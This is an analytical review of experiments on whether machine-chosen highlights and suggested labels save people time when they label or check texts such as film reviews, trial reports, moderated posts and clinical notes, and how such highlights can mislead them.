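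Checking several labels on one text also reduces the saving, because a reviewer can check them all in a single reading. Suppose a reviewer has five labels to check on a 3,000-word trial report, and each passage fails to settle its label one time in five, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails, so that the reviewer has to read the whole report, is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Reading the five passages takes 75 seconds, and the full reading adds 504 seconds on average. The total is 579 seconds, compared with 750 for reading the report without the passages. That saves 23%, compared with 78% for a single label.

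The model is also biased in the other direction, because it adds 5 seconds for the checker to decide and click but no time for the re-reader, who also has to decide. It doesn't account for errors either. A checker who never falls back to reading the full text finishes the 600-word article in 15 seconds, but will accept every wrong label that has a convincing passage.

### How fast people read, and how much they skip

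The rate of 240 words a minute is close to the best available average. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, which is lower than the often-repeated 300. People reading in a second language are slower. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. Across that range, re-reading the 600-word article takes 120 to 206 seconds and checking its label from a short passage takes 37 to 60, so readers at the slow end save 146 seconds and those at the fast end save 83.

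But checkers may not read every word. The psychologist Ronald Carver estimated that people skim for ideas at about 450 words a minute and scan for particular words at about 650. Brysbaert doubts most of Carver's distinctions between reading speeds but accepts the one between reading and scanning. Scanning the 600-word article takes 55 seconds, compared with 150 for reading it. A checker who reads the passage at normal speed and scans the article when necessary takes 26 seconds, so the saving shrinks from 105 seconds to 29. On the 60-word post, scanning takes about 6 seconds and checking with the passage takes about 10, so the passage makes the work slower. Scanning is realistic when the checker is looking for a name or a drug, but it would be a poor way to judge whether a review is mostly positive.

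Timing studies of search results suggest that people skip a great deal of the text. In these studies, participants judge whether a document is relevant to a topic, and some see only a summary or an excerpt. *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval* (Zhang, Cormack and colleagues, 2018) cites two of them. In Sanderson's 1998 study, participants took 24 seconds to judge a summary and 61 to judge a full document, and were almost as accurate with the summary. In 2010, Smucker and Jethani measured 15.5 seconds for a summary and 49 for a full document. Their participants were less likely to call a document relevant when they saw only the summary, as one would expect if some summaries left out the relevant part.

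*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) found a smaller difference. Forty-eight people, nearly all students, judged the relevance of New York Times articles on six topics, with a limit of 15, 30 or 60 seconds per article. They took an average of 14.9 seconds for a full article and 10.6 for a one-paragraph excerpt. Their answers matched the official judgments 70% of the time with the article and 72% with the excerpt, a difference that could easily be chance. At 240 words a minute, 14.9 seconds is enough for 60 words, so the participants were not reading the articles through. The time limits explain only part of this, because people who had 60 seconds spent 21 on a full article.

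Rahbariasl's excerpts also test the remedy for labels that say something is absent, since each excerpt was the paragraph that a classifier rated most relevant. When an article was not relevant, participants wrongly called it relevant 27% of the time with the excerpt and 26% with the full text. When it was relevant, they correctly called it relevant 68% of the time with the excerpt and 63% with the full text. So the top-rated paragraph was about as good as a hurried look at the whole article for ruling out relevance, and slightly better for detecting it. However, the classifier was trained on the official judgments for these topics, so its excerpts were probably better than a new system could provide.

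The effect of excerpts varied widely by topic. For the use of dogs in law enforcement, accuracy was 80% with excerpts and 63% with full articles. For human smuggling, it was 66% with excerpts and 73% with full articles. This may be because one paragraph about a police dog is enough to show that an article is relevant, whereas an article on smuggling counted as relevant only if at least ten people had been smuggled, and that number may appear in a different paragraph from the incident. But this explanation doesn't fit every topic, since excerpts helped with eye damage from ultraviolet light, where readers also had to connect two facts. With only 20 articles per topic, a few unusual ones could produce such differences.

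People seem to skim even when they are checking that something is absent from a text. Rahbariasl cites a 2011 study by Wang in which eight students judged legal documents and spent about as long on irrelevant documents as on relevant ones. The irrelevant documents should have taken longer if the students had read them to the end and stopped at the first relevant passage in the others. The students judged between 13 and 83 documents an hour (277 to 43 seconds each), so the choice of checker could affect checking time more than the highlighting does.

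People can judge a document well by skimming it. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) found that crowd workers' judgments matched editors' best when the workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document, and that a time limit improved their judgments. Thirty seconds is enough to read 120 words. For judgments of this kind, *L*/*r* therefore overstates how long people take without highlights, and savings calculated from it are too large. It remains a fair estimate for a checker who must read every word, such as a reviewer looking for a sentence that contradicts "double blind".

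### What people can tell from the passage alone

In the model, *q* is a guess, but experiments in which people saw only the rationale help narrow it down. Jain and colleagues, who developed the FRESH method, ran one in 2020 with BERT-generation models. They took 100 film reviews, and 100 reading questions from the MultiRC dataset, in which the task is to decide whether a proposed answer to a question about a text is true. Three crowd workers labelled each extract, and the majority label was used. The extracts chosen by machine or at random contained about 30% of a film review or 20% of a MultiRC text, either as one unbroken stretch or as scattered words.

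| Source of the extract | Film reviews, unbroken | Film reviews, scattered | MultiRC, unbroken | MultiRC, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Lei and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| FRESH | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

With the passages that human annotators had marked, accuracy was 0.99 on film reviews and 0.87 on MultiRC.

A random stretch of a film review was enough for the right label in 84% of cases. The label "positive" depends on the balance of opinion across the review, but reviewers repeat their opinions, so almost any long stretch is a good sample of the whole. Carton and colleagues found this redundancy in 2020 when they randomly deleted words from human highlights. As they deleted more words, a classifier given only the highlights kept most of its confidence on film reviews but lost it quickly on MultiRC. The reader of a MultiRC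 highlight needs all of its two to four sentences together, so an extract with only one of them may be useless. On MultiRC questions, FRESH beat a random stretch by only four points, which could be chance with 100 texts.

These accuracies give a rough estimate of *q*. Suppose each passage either settles the label or leaves the reader guessing between two labels, with half of the guesses right. If a share *s* of the passages settle the label, accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. An accuracy of 0.92 then means that 84% of passages settled the label, so a checker who could tell which ones didn't would need the full text in 16% of cases. The table applies this estimate to the average text lengths in the experiment, 728 words for film reviews and 297 for MultiRC, with a passage of 30% or 20% of the text and the same reading rate and fixed time as before.

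| Text and unbroken passage | Estimated *q* | Re-reading | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review, marked by people | 0.02 | 182 s | 63 s |
| Film review, FRESH | 0.16 | 182 s | 89 s |
| Film review, random | 0.32 | 182 s | 118 s |
| MultiRC, marked by people | 0.26 | 74 s | 39 s |
| MultiRC, FRESH | 0.62 | 74 s | 66 s |
| MultiRC, random | 0.70 | 74 s | 72 s |

On film reviews, even a random passage would save a third of the time. On MultiRC, the passages chosen by FRESH, a 2020 system, would save 8 seconds out of 74, although good passages could save nearly half the time. The choice of passage limits the saving there, and current language models would probably choose better than FRESH did.

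These estimates assume that people notice when a passage isn't enough. Confidence ratings collected by Jain and colleagues, on a scale from 1 to 4, give some reason to doubt this. With the unbroken MultiRC passages selected by Lei and colleagues' method, participants were right 57% of the time, little better than chance, yet their confidence averaged 2.9. With the human passages, they were right 87% of the time and their confidence averaged 3.5. Someone who feels fairly sure after reading a useless passage will not go back to the full text, and may save time but get the label wrong.

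For the film reviews, where human passages gave a near-perfect result, the annotators knew the correct label and marked phrases that supported it, so each passage pointed to the right answer. When a classifier is wrong, its passage is likely to support the wrong label, and someone who sees only that passage may well agree with the classifier. Jain and colleagues did not test for this or measure how long people took.

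### How long should the passage be?

To vary the length of the passage, Shen and colleagues built a model, again using BERT, that extracts a chosen share of a text. They applied it to 100 film reviews. Crowd workers saw between 10% and 50% of each review and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. A varying number of dots replaced the missing text, so that workers couldn't infer the review's length. Other workers saw the same amount of randomly chosen text. None of the 110 workers saw the same review twice, so they couldn't piece it together from several extracts.

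At 10% of the text, the model's extracts were no better than random text, with an accuracy of 0.61 compared with 0.63. Longer extracts helped, but the gains levelled off at around 40%. At that length, participants recognised 76% of the negative reviews and 85% of the positive ones, compared with 63% and 79% for random text. This experiment too included only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so it doesn't show how people would judge passages supporting a wrong label.

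Under the guessing assumption, these results suggest that extracts of about 30% of the text would save the most time. They would cut reading time by about a quarter, before subtracting the fixed cost. At 10% of the text, about 78% of the extracts would fail to settle the label, so *f* + *q* is 0.88 and the checker saves very little. The sum falls to about 0.76 at 30%, then rises to 0.88 again at 50%, because the extra reading takes more time than it saves by preventing a few fallbacks.

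That is much less than the half that FRESH seemed to save with passages of 30%. Part of the difference comes from majority voting. Participants in Shen and colleagues' study were right about 77% of the time with 30% of the text. If three such people voted and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 87% of the time. A person checking labels alone should expect accuracy closer to 77%. The form of the extract matters too, since Jain and colleagues found that people did better with one unbroken stretch of a review than with scattered words.

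Both experiments hid the rest of the text, so the passage was the only evidence for the label. With a highlight, the reader can look beyond the highlighted passage, but may end up reading the whole review.

### Passages that are slow to check

In practice, the fixed time *c* varies, because some explanations take longer to work through than others of the same length. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured which kinds of complexity add the most time. They recruited 600 crowd workers for six experiments. After they excluded workers who failed the practice questions and one who took over ten minutes on a single question, 70 to 88 remained in each experiment.

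The explanations were short lists of rules about invented aliens. In one set, participants saw what an alien was doing, rules such as "weekend and raining → sad", and a recommended meal. They had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the rules. A second set had the same structure but dealt with symptoms and drugs. Because the aliens were invented, participants could not rely on their own knowledge. The researchers asked them to put accuracy first and speed second.

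| Added complexity | Extra time, meals | Extra time, drugs |
|---|---|---|
| One more line of rules | 3.8 s | 3.3 s |
| One more item in the rule's outcome | 1.3 s | 1.7 s |
| One more newly defined concept | 8.4 s | 4.6 s |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 s | 2.1 s |

New concepts slowed participants the most. For example, one rule defined "windy" as "coughing or checking the news", and participants had to apply that definition before they could use a later rule. Participants were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the meaning each time, although Narayanan and colleagues had expected definitions to save time by keeping the other rules short. Complexity mainly slowed people down; accuracy changed little in any of the experiments, apart from a slight decline with longer lists.

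Extracts often depend on definitions that appear elsewhere in the document. "Team B scored all outcomes" supports "low risk" only if the reader knows that Team B was unaware of the treatments. The meal experiment gives a rough idea of how long looking up a definition might take, although it used rules about aliens rather than passages from a document, and participants checked only whether an answer followed from the rules, not whether the rules were true. If a lookup takes as long as a new concept did in that experiment, checking the 60-word post would take 20 seconds instead of 12, longer than the 15 seconds needed to read the whole post. A system could save some of this time by highlighting the definition along with the sentence that uses it. At four words a second, a ten-word definition would add only 2.5 seconds of reading.

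## Do highlights make people faster at labelling a text?

Researchers have mostly timed labelling with crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a few cents each. These experiments tested whether highlights help people label texts themselves, so a speedup doesn't show that people would also check a classifier's labels faster. The results depend heavily on the task and the quality of the highlights, although in one experiment workers sped up even when every highlight was useless.

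### Useful highlights and useless ones

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, asked workers three questions. Two were about abstracts of research papers, and asked whether the paper described a study involving people over 60 and whether it described technology for online social interaction. The third was whether an Amazon review was about a book. The highlights came from other crowd workers, who had marked the reasons for their own answers. Two researchers graded a highlight as useful if it could help a worker reach the right answer, even if a better passage existed, and as useless if it gave no relevant information or could mislead the worker.

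In the first experiment, 1,337 workers gave 14,085 judgments. Each worker saw one of six versions of the task. In four versions, the highlights were useful in 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents. The fifth merged several people's highlights, emphasizing words more when more people had marked them, and the sixth showed plain text. The instructions said only that highlights might help.

| | Older adults | Social technology | Amazon reviews |
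|---|---|---|---|
| Median time, plain text | 12.75 s | 32.52 s | 15.62 s |
| Median time, fastest version | 12.41 s (merged) | 18.51 s (0% useful) | 9.45 s (100% useful) |
| Median accuracy, plain text | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Median accuracy, 100% useful | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Useful highlights made workers significantly faster on two of the three tasks. On Amazon reviews, they cut the median time by 40%. They made no significant difference on the question about older adults, which workers without highlights already answered in under 13 seconds. Ramírez and colleagues think workers could look for phrases such as "aged 60 and older", which would leave little reading for highlights to save.

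Useful highlights did not significantly raise accuracy on any task. The rise from 0.67 to 0.78 could be due to chance. Workers judged only eight or nine abstracts each on average, so one more right answer raised a worker's score by more than ten percentage points.

Poor highlights lowered accuracy. On Amazon reviews, workers whose highlights were 33% useful did significantly worse than every other group. When Ramírez and colleagues pooled the judgments on the social technology question, the F1 score was 0.717 with plain text, 0.725 to 0.744 with good highlights, and 0.178 to 0.551 with misleading ones. Some of that gap may be because the abstracts with misleading highlights were harder to begin with.

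### Why did useless highlights speed people up?

On the social technology question, workers were fastest when all their highlights were useless. Their median time was 18.51 seconds, 43% less than with plain text. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that these workers learned to ignore the highlights and looked at other parts of the abstract. That would help explain why they were faster than the workers with 33% useful highlights, who had to decide each time whether to trust them.

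But workers who ignore the highlights should take about as long as workers with plain text, not 14 seconds less. The F1 scores don't fit the explanation well either. Within this group, F1 was 0.700 with uninformative highlights and 0.333 with misleading ones. Workers who had stopped using the highlights should have scored about the same in both cases, unless the abstracts with misleading highlights were much harder.

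Some of the workers may have believed the highlights, and others may have taken them as a sign that the task was easy and read less. The workers also had a reason to hurry because they earned five cents per abstract. At this group's median speed, a worker earns about $9.70 an hour, compared with $5.50 at the plain-text speed. Professionals have different incentives. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), content moderators sped up by only 7.4%, and only with structured explanations.

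Speed alone is therefore a poor sign of whether people are checking the evidence. A manager who saw the median decision time fall from 32 seconds to 18 could not tell whether the highlights were helping workers find the evidence or encouraging them to skip it. To find out, the manager would have to mix in texts with known labels, some with misleading highlights, and count the errors.

### Long pages and machine-made highlights

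The second experiment used only the social technology question and abstracts of at least about 300 words. The highlights were useful in 83% of the abstracts. One version of the task put six abstracts on each page instead of three, and another had twelve pages instead of six.

| | Plain text | With highlights | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer pages | 23.43 s | 13.09 s | 44% |
| Longer task | 31.45 s | 20.65 s | 34% |

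Median accuracy was 0.67 in all four groups. Reading 300 words at the average rate takes 75 seconds, so even the workers with plain text were skimming, and highlights apparently helped the others skim more selectively. In the first experiment too, workers took only one to five seconds longer to decide when the abstracts or reviews were more than three times as long.

On the longer pages, many workers gave up before submitting anything. Only 23% of those assigned to plain text did the task, compared with 41% of those assigned to highlights. Ramírez and colleagues point out that the workers who stayed in the plain-text group may therefore have been more committed, which would distort the accuracy comparison. This could also exaggerate the time saved by highlights, if committed workers read more carefully. Employers would still benefit from having fewer people abandon the task.

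In the third experiment, 1,035 workers saw highlights chosen by three programs. Two of them picked sentences for a summary, regardless of the question. The other, a BERT model trained to answer questions, picked a passage for each question. Between 18% and 62% of the highlights were useful, depending on the program and the task.

On the social technology question, all three programs made workers faster, but the pooled F1 score fell from 0.733 with plain text to about 0.68. On Amazon reviews, the programs did not make workers significantly faster, and the score fell from 0.938 to between 0.891 and 0.911. When the researchers showed only the useful machine highlights, workers were faster on both tasks, with scores of 0.712 and 0.924. None of these versions significantly changed the accuracy of individual workers, so the drops in F1 are less certain than the gains in speed.

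The question-answering program was particularly weak on labels that mean something is absent, because it looked for evidence even when there was none. For a paper unrelated to social technology, it might highlight a sentence that made the paper seem relevant. Ramírez and colleagues would prefer no highlight in such cases. A missing highlight can also save time. *POTATO* (2022) describes an annotation tool that marks keywords. When a long document contained no marked keywords, the annotator quickly concluded that none of the labels applied. Without keyword marking, she read such documents twice. This shortcut can fail if the keyword list is incomplete, because a document whose only relevant phrases are missing from the list looks the same as one with no evidence.

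### How bad highlights affect reading

Ramírez and colleagues cite a 2009 psychology study by Gier, Kreiner and Natz-Gonzalez, in which irrelevant highlights already in a text impaired readers' comprehension. Gier, Kreiner and colleagues (2011) later found, in *Using an Electronic Highlighter to Eliminate the Negative Effects*, that the harm disappeared when readers marked the text themselves with an electronic highlighter. Asking workers to mark their own evidence might protect them in a similar way, but it could use up the time that highlights are supposed to save. Marking phrases roughly doubled the time that most of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators took.

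The harm may also depend on the reader. Dodson, Freund and Kopak (2017), in *Do highlights affect comprehension?*, divided readers into those who typically rely on external cues to organise information and those who rely on their own. Irrelevant highlights significantly reduced comprehension only in the second group, although one would expect them to mislead the first group more. Both experiments measured how well people understood a passage, which is a different task from labelling it, but they suggest that self-reliant readers cannot simply ignore bad highlights.

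### Three highlighted words and a hidden label

*Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019) found that highlights made people faster and more accurate. Crowd workers labelled film reviews as positive or negative and sorted book descriptions into nine categories. The model was a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Workers never saw the model's label, but in two of the three conditions they saw three highlighted words.

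LIME, the deletion method described earlier, chose the words in one condition. In the other, a simpler method called COVAR chose words whose presence correlated with the model's predicted label across the whole test set.

| | Plain text | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, time | 8.91 s | 7.18 s | 6.66 s |
| Film reviews, accuracy | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Books, time | 8.67 s | 8.10 s | 8.12 s |
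| Books, accuracy | 61.7% | 64.5% | 65.9% |

The film reviews were 400 to 1,000 characters long, or roughly 70 to 175 words. Even the shortest would take 17 seconds to read at the average rate, so these workers were skimming too.

Schmidt and Biessmann combine speed and agreement into one measure, the information transfer rate. If *H* stands for the labels that people choose, *M* for the model's labels and *t* for the average time per text, the rate is

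ITR = *I*(*H*, *M*) / *t*.

The numerator is the mutual information, which measures how much one set of labels reveals about the other:

*I*(*H*, *M*) = Σ *p*(*h*, *m*) · log₂ [*p*(*h*, *m*) / (*p*(*h*) · *p*(*m*))].

The sum runs over all pairs of a human label *h* and a model label *m*, and *p*(*h*, *m*) is the share of texts with that pair. With two equally common labels, the result is 1 bit if people always agree with the model and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Dividing by the time gives bits per second.

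Computed with the true labels, *Y*, instead of the model's, the rate measures how productively people label. For film reviews, it rose from 0.028 bits per second with plain text to 0.060 with COVAR, which is why Schmidt and Biessmann write that explanations "more than doubled productivity". People produced only a third more labels per hour. The rest of the gain came from higher accuracy, because mutual information rises steeply as people get more labels right. If people make mistakes equally often on positive and negative reviews, 78% accuracy gives 0.24 bits per review and 84.5% gives 0.38.

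### When people follow the model

Accuracy may have risen because the highlights passed on the hidden label of a model that was better than the workers. The model was right on about 87% of film reviews, and workers with plain text on 78%. A worker who sees the words "hilarious", "fun" and "charming" highlighted can easily guess what the model predicted. The same hint would be harmful when the model is wrong, so Schmidt and Biessmann propose a trust coefficient:

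*T* = ITR with the model's labels / ITR with the true labels.

A coefficient above 1 means that people's labels follow the model's more closely than they follow the true labels. When both rates come from the same judgments, the time is the same in each and cancels out, leaving *I*(*H*, *M*) / *I*(*H*, *Y*). The coefficient therefore doesn't show whether people slowed down when they had doubts, although Schmidt and Biessmann say that it also reflects how long people take to decide.

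For film reviews, the coefficient was 0.713 with plain text, 0.961 with LIME and 1.215 with COVAR. Schmidt and Biessmann conclude that people trusted the model too much with COVAR. They are less worried about LIME because its coefficient stayed below 1, but it was still well above the plain-text value, so the LIME highlights also drew people towards the model. For books, the coefficient barely changed, from 0.946 to 0.959 with COVAR.

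The table gives a rough estimate, based on the published figures, of what happened to the model's errors. The estimate assumes that people erred equally often on positive and negative reviews, and that the model labelled 87% of the reviews in the experiment correctly, as it did on the full test set.

| Right answers by people | Model right (87 reviews) | Model wrong (13 reviews) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
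| Plain text | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| COVAR highlights | 80 | 5 | 85 |

On this estimate, people with highlights correctly labelled ten more of the reviews the model got right, and three fewer of those it got wrong. Their overall accuracy improved, but they did worse on the model's mistakes, which matter most to someone checking it. With a less accurate model, the losses could exceed the gains.

*Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023) reports mixed effects from highlights on a related task, in which people had up to three minutes to choose the article that best matched a given text. People who saw highlights from SHAP, which scores how much each word contributes to a model's output, were faster than people without highlights but less accurate on hard questions. Highlights from a summarising program made people slower, and less accurate on hard questions. Highlights based on words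 that the texts had in common made people faster, and more accurate on hard questions.

### Random colours and privacy policies

A newer classifier did not produce larger savings. Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023) used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*. Their method, CLS-A, shades each word according to the attention weight it receives when the model forms its prediction. They compared it with LIME, SHAP and random shading. One hundred employees of one data science consultancy each labelled 100 texts.

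| Task | CLS-A | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 10.52 s | 10.83 s | 10.74 s | 11.21 s |
| Film genre, first pair | 9.13 s | 8.72 s | 8.74 s | 8.79 s |
| Film genre, second pair | 10.85 s | 11.25 s | 11.66 s | 12.28 s |

Participants took 6% less time with CLS-A than with random shading on the sentiment task, 12% less on one pair of genres, and no less on the other pair. Accuracy differed by at most three points between the two kinds of shading. The film reviews in the sentiment task were only 32 to 50 words long and take 8 to 12.5 seconds to read in full, so participants probably read most of each one whatever the shading.

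Nobody in this experiment saw plain text. If random shading distracts readers, the measured saving is larger than it would have been against plain text. Schmidt and Biessmann found some evidence of such distraction in a separate test on book descriptions, where random highlights lowered the information transfer rate by 4.5% compared with no highlights. The experiment also included only texts that the model had classified correctly, so it cannot show whether the shading would have led people to repeat the model's errors.

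Highlights should save more time on much longer texts. *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites' Privacy Policies* (Wilson, Schaub and colleagues, 2016) tested them on the privacy policies of news and shopping websites, which averaged 41 paragraphs. Each of 360 workers answered nine questions about one policy, such as whether the site collects financial information. Workers saw either plain text or a policy in which a classifier had highlighted the five or ten paragraphs most relevant to each question.

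The researchers later found errors in their analysis. Wilson, Schaub and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Privacy Policies at Scale*, give the corrected results:

| | Plain text | Ten paragraphs | Five paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time for nine questions | 19 min 14 s | 18 min 21 s | 16 min 40 s |
| Accuracy of agreed answers | 98.4% | 97.0% | 96.8% |

Highlighting five paragraphs cut the median time by 13%, but the differences in time were not statistically significant. Ramírez and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that highlights reduce the time. The plain-text answers also came from an earlier round of the project, so the researchers had not randomly assigned workers to plain text or highlights. *Corrigendum for "Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites' Privacy Policies"* (2016) withdrew the study's claim that highlights made the task seem easier.

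The researchers counted an answer only if at least 80% of the workers on that policy agreed on it, so the high accuracy doesn't show that individual workers were careful. Workers reached that level of agreement on 63 to 66 of the 90 questions that had a reliable reference answer. With five highlighted paragraphs, for example, they got 61 of 63 right. The accuracy figures leave out the other questions, on which highlights might have misled some workers.

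The small saving makes sense because the workers kept reading outside the highlights. Nearly half said they always read some of the unmarked text, and almost all the others did so when the highlighted paragraphs didn't contain the answer. They also selected unmarked passages as evidence for all nine questions. This was reasonable, since one section of a policy may rule out sharing data and another may list exceptions.

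### Do current models change the result?

The machine highlights of 2019 were often useless, and current language models would probably do much better. Ramírez and colleagues found that workers were clearly faster when at least two-thirds of the documents had useful highlights, but none of their three programs reached that level. Current models' quotes often support only part of a claim, but even a partial quote could point a worker to the right place in the text.

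The closest recent experiments on labelling show people a suggested label, so they don't test the effect of highlights. *AnnoABSA* (2026) describes a tool for recording which aspects of a product or service a review praises or criticises. A language model's suggestions cut the average time of eight annotators by 30%, from 34.80 to 24.19 seconds per example. The paper also cites a 73% saving from a 2025 study by Sahitaj and colleagues on finding propaganda in tweets. Some of the saving may come from annotators accepting suggestions they agree with instead of entering the same answers by hand. Nguyen and colleagues tested highlights with language models in 2025 and found that the highlights made people faster, but the task was to verify an answer.

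In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), suggested labels did not make people faster, but they did change which labels people chose. The study had 410 people label texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from GPT-4 or a Llama model. One version listed the suggestions after the text, another added that they came from AI, and a third highlighted the suggested answers among the options.

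## Do professionals save time in real work?

Professionals may save less time than crowd workers, because they know where to look in a document and may have to answer for a wrong label. Crowd workers are often new to a task and earn more per hour if they hurry. In studies that timed individual people, the savings ranged from nothing to about 60%. Most of these studies gave people a suggested answer, with or without highlights, so it is hard to tell how much the highlights contributed.

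### Trial reports with the labels filled in

In 2019 Soboczenski and colleagues tested RobotReviewer with 41 volunteers, two-thirds of whom had completed at least five systematic reviews. Each volunteer assessed four trial reports from a pool of 52. For each report they answered four questions about bias, including one about the blinding of outcome assessment, and marked the text that supported each answer. RobotReviewer had already filled in the labels and highlights on two of the reports, and the volunteers could approve or change them. The other two reports were unmarked.

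The volunteers took 755 seconds per report on average with suggestions and 824 without, a saving of 8%. But the paper's main result is a saving of 25%: a relative time of 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.92. Both figures come from the same 164 assessments. The first compares average seconds. The second compares the average logarithms of the times, which measures proportional change. An invented example with three reviewers shows how far apart the two can be:

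| Reviewer | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 s | 240 s | 0.60 |
| B | 600 s | 360 s | 0.60 |
| C | 1,400 s | 1,600 s | 1.14 |
| Average | 800 s | 733 s | 0.74 |

Reviewers A and B together save 400 seconds, but C takes 200 longer, so the average time falls by only 8%. Averaging the logarithms of the times gives each reviewer's ratio equal weight and yields a 26% saving. Something similar probably happened in the real study, where a few assessments took very long. The standard deviation was 717 seconds without suggestions and 868 with them, which was more than the average time with suggestions.

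The statistical model also adjusted for how fast each person usually works. The adjustment made the estimate more precise, but it can't explain the gap, because every volunteer did two reports of each kind, so a slow volunteer lengthened both averages.

The 25% figure describes a typical report, but a team budgeting its hours needs the difference in average time. If two people each assess 100 trials, the suggestions would save them just under 4 of the 46 hours they would spend together. Some of the time saved is clerical, since the volunteers had to select the supporting text by hand when RobotReviewer had not done so.

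### Why acceptance is not accuracy

The volunteers kept 91% of the suggested labels (301 of 328) and left 62% of the highlights unchanged. They edited most of the other highlights and replaced only 4% entirely. These figures measure how often the volunteers changed the suggestions, not how often the suggestions were right. A volunteer could accept 100% of the labels by approving them all unread or by reading every article closely and finding no mistakes. Telling these cases apart requires an independent standard, but Soboczenski and colleagues compared the suggestions only with the volunteers' final answers.

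The volunteers may have accepted some wrong labels. On the blinding of outcome assessment, they kept 75 of 82 suggestions (91%). In 2016, RobotReviewer's network matched the reference label on this question for only about 70% of reports. The 2019 version combined that network with a second classifier, which may have made it more accurate, and reviewers might find either label acceptable in borderline cases. But with a gap of 20 points, the volunteers probably also kept some labels that they would not have chosen themselves.

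Soboczenski and colleagues argue that the volunteers were not simply approving suggestions, because they spent over 12 minutes on each report and edited more than a third of the highlights. Many of them were clearly working on the highlighted passages, but it is less clear whether they also searched the unmarked text for contrary evidence. One participant warned that reviewers might look only at the suggested text.

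### The same tool in two working reviews

*Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* (2022) describes how researchers at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health later tried RobotReviewer in two reviews already under way. Six reviewers assessed 26 trials. They read the tool's judgments, made their own, and then agreed on a final answer with a colleague. They accepted 83% of the tool's judgments and 81% of each other's, a difference that could easily be chance.

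The tool had an advantage in this comparison because it assigned one of only two labels, "low" or "high/unclear", while the reviewers chose among three and so had more ways to disagree with each other. The reviewers also had an advantage, because the researchers compared each reviewer's judgment with a final answer that the same reviewer had helped to reach.

Nearly half of the corrections to the tool (13 of 27) were about the blinding of outcome assessment. The reviewers accepted the other 27 of its 40 judgments on that question, or 68%, which is close to the network's score in 2016 and far below the 91% in the earlier study. One reason for the lower rate may be that some of the Norwegian reviewers wrote their assessments in a separate document instead of approving a completed form. The trials were also different, and two of the newer reviewers found this question hard when the outcomes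 came from registries.

In 8 of the 160 cases, the tool suggested "low" where the reviewers finally chose "unclear" or "high". A review team would worry most about these errors because they make a trial look more reliable than it is.

The researchers had planned to compare the tool with fully manual work, but neither project leader wanted a manual arm. The reviewers were asked to log their time, but there were no manual times to compare it with.

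Newer reviewers used the extracted sentences to find the right part of the article, and didn't mind if some of the text was irrelevant. Reviewers with ten or more years of experience found the extra text distracting. All six reviewers were willing to use the tool again, but most wanted to keep two human reviewers for each trial. With two reviewers, the tool saves time only if it makes each of them faster or shortens their discussions.

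### Seconds saved by moderators

Content moderators read much shorter texts. Calabrese and colleagues asked 25 experienced Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each, 800 in each of three conditions. In the first, they saw only the post. In the second, they also saw the policy rule it supposedly broke. In the third, the post had tags marking details such as which words named the target and which made a dehumanising comparison.

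The moderators spent about 18 seconds on each post. The tags saved them 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, with no significant change in accuracy. In an hour of uninterrupted work, a moderator would check about 214 posts instead of 198. The policy text saved no time. It was the same for every post that broke a given rule, and it didn't point to any words in the post. In a survey afterwards, 80% of the moderators said they looked at the policy text only when in doubt, and 12% said they ignored it. 60% said they used the tags consistently.

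Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with the tags, 13 showed no significant change and three became slower. All three had seen the tagged posts first. Calabrese and colleagues think moderators needed time to get used to the posts, which nearly half of them described as different from those they usually see.

The researchers used tags written by people and simulated errors in them, because the best model for producing tags had an F1 score of only 53%. One post in ten broke no rule but had tags suggesting that it did, and another one in ten broke a rule but had a wrong tag. The 7.4% saving is therefore an estimate for a system that tags 80% of posts correctly, which no available model could do at the time. Current language models would probably come much closer. But even perfect tags might not save much more time, because the moderators said they still had to read the post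 for context.

### Suggested codes in hospitals

Hospitals translate patients' records into standard diagnosis codes, which affect how much the hospitals are paid. There are tens of thousands of codes, so a coder has to search for the right one as well as read the record. Most of the software in these studies suggests codes without marking the evidence, so the results show how much time a suggested code can save.

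Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, tested a tool that lists five to seven likely codes. Fifteen people from Norway and Sweden, most of them with over five years' experience, each coded ten long hospital notes and then ten short ones. The long notes averaged 307 words and the short ones 166. One group used the tool only for the short notes, and the other only for the long ones. These are the median times per note:

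| | First group (9 people) | Second group (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Long notes | 270 s without the tool | 122 s with the tool |
| Short notes | 119 s with the tool | 102 s without the tool |

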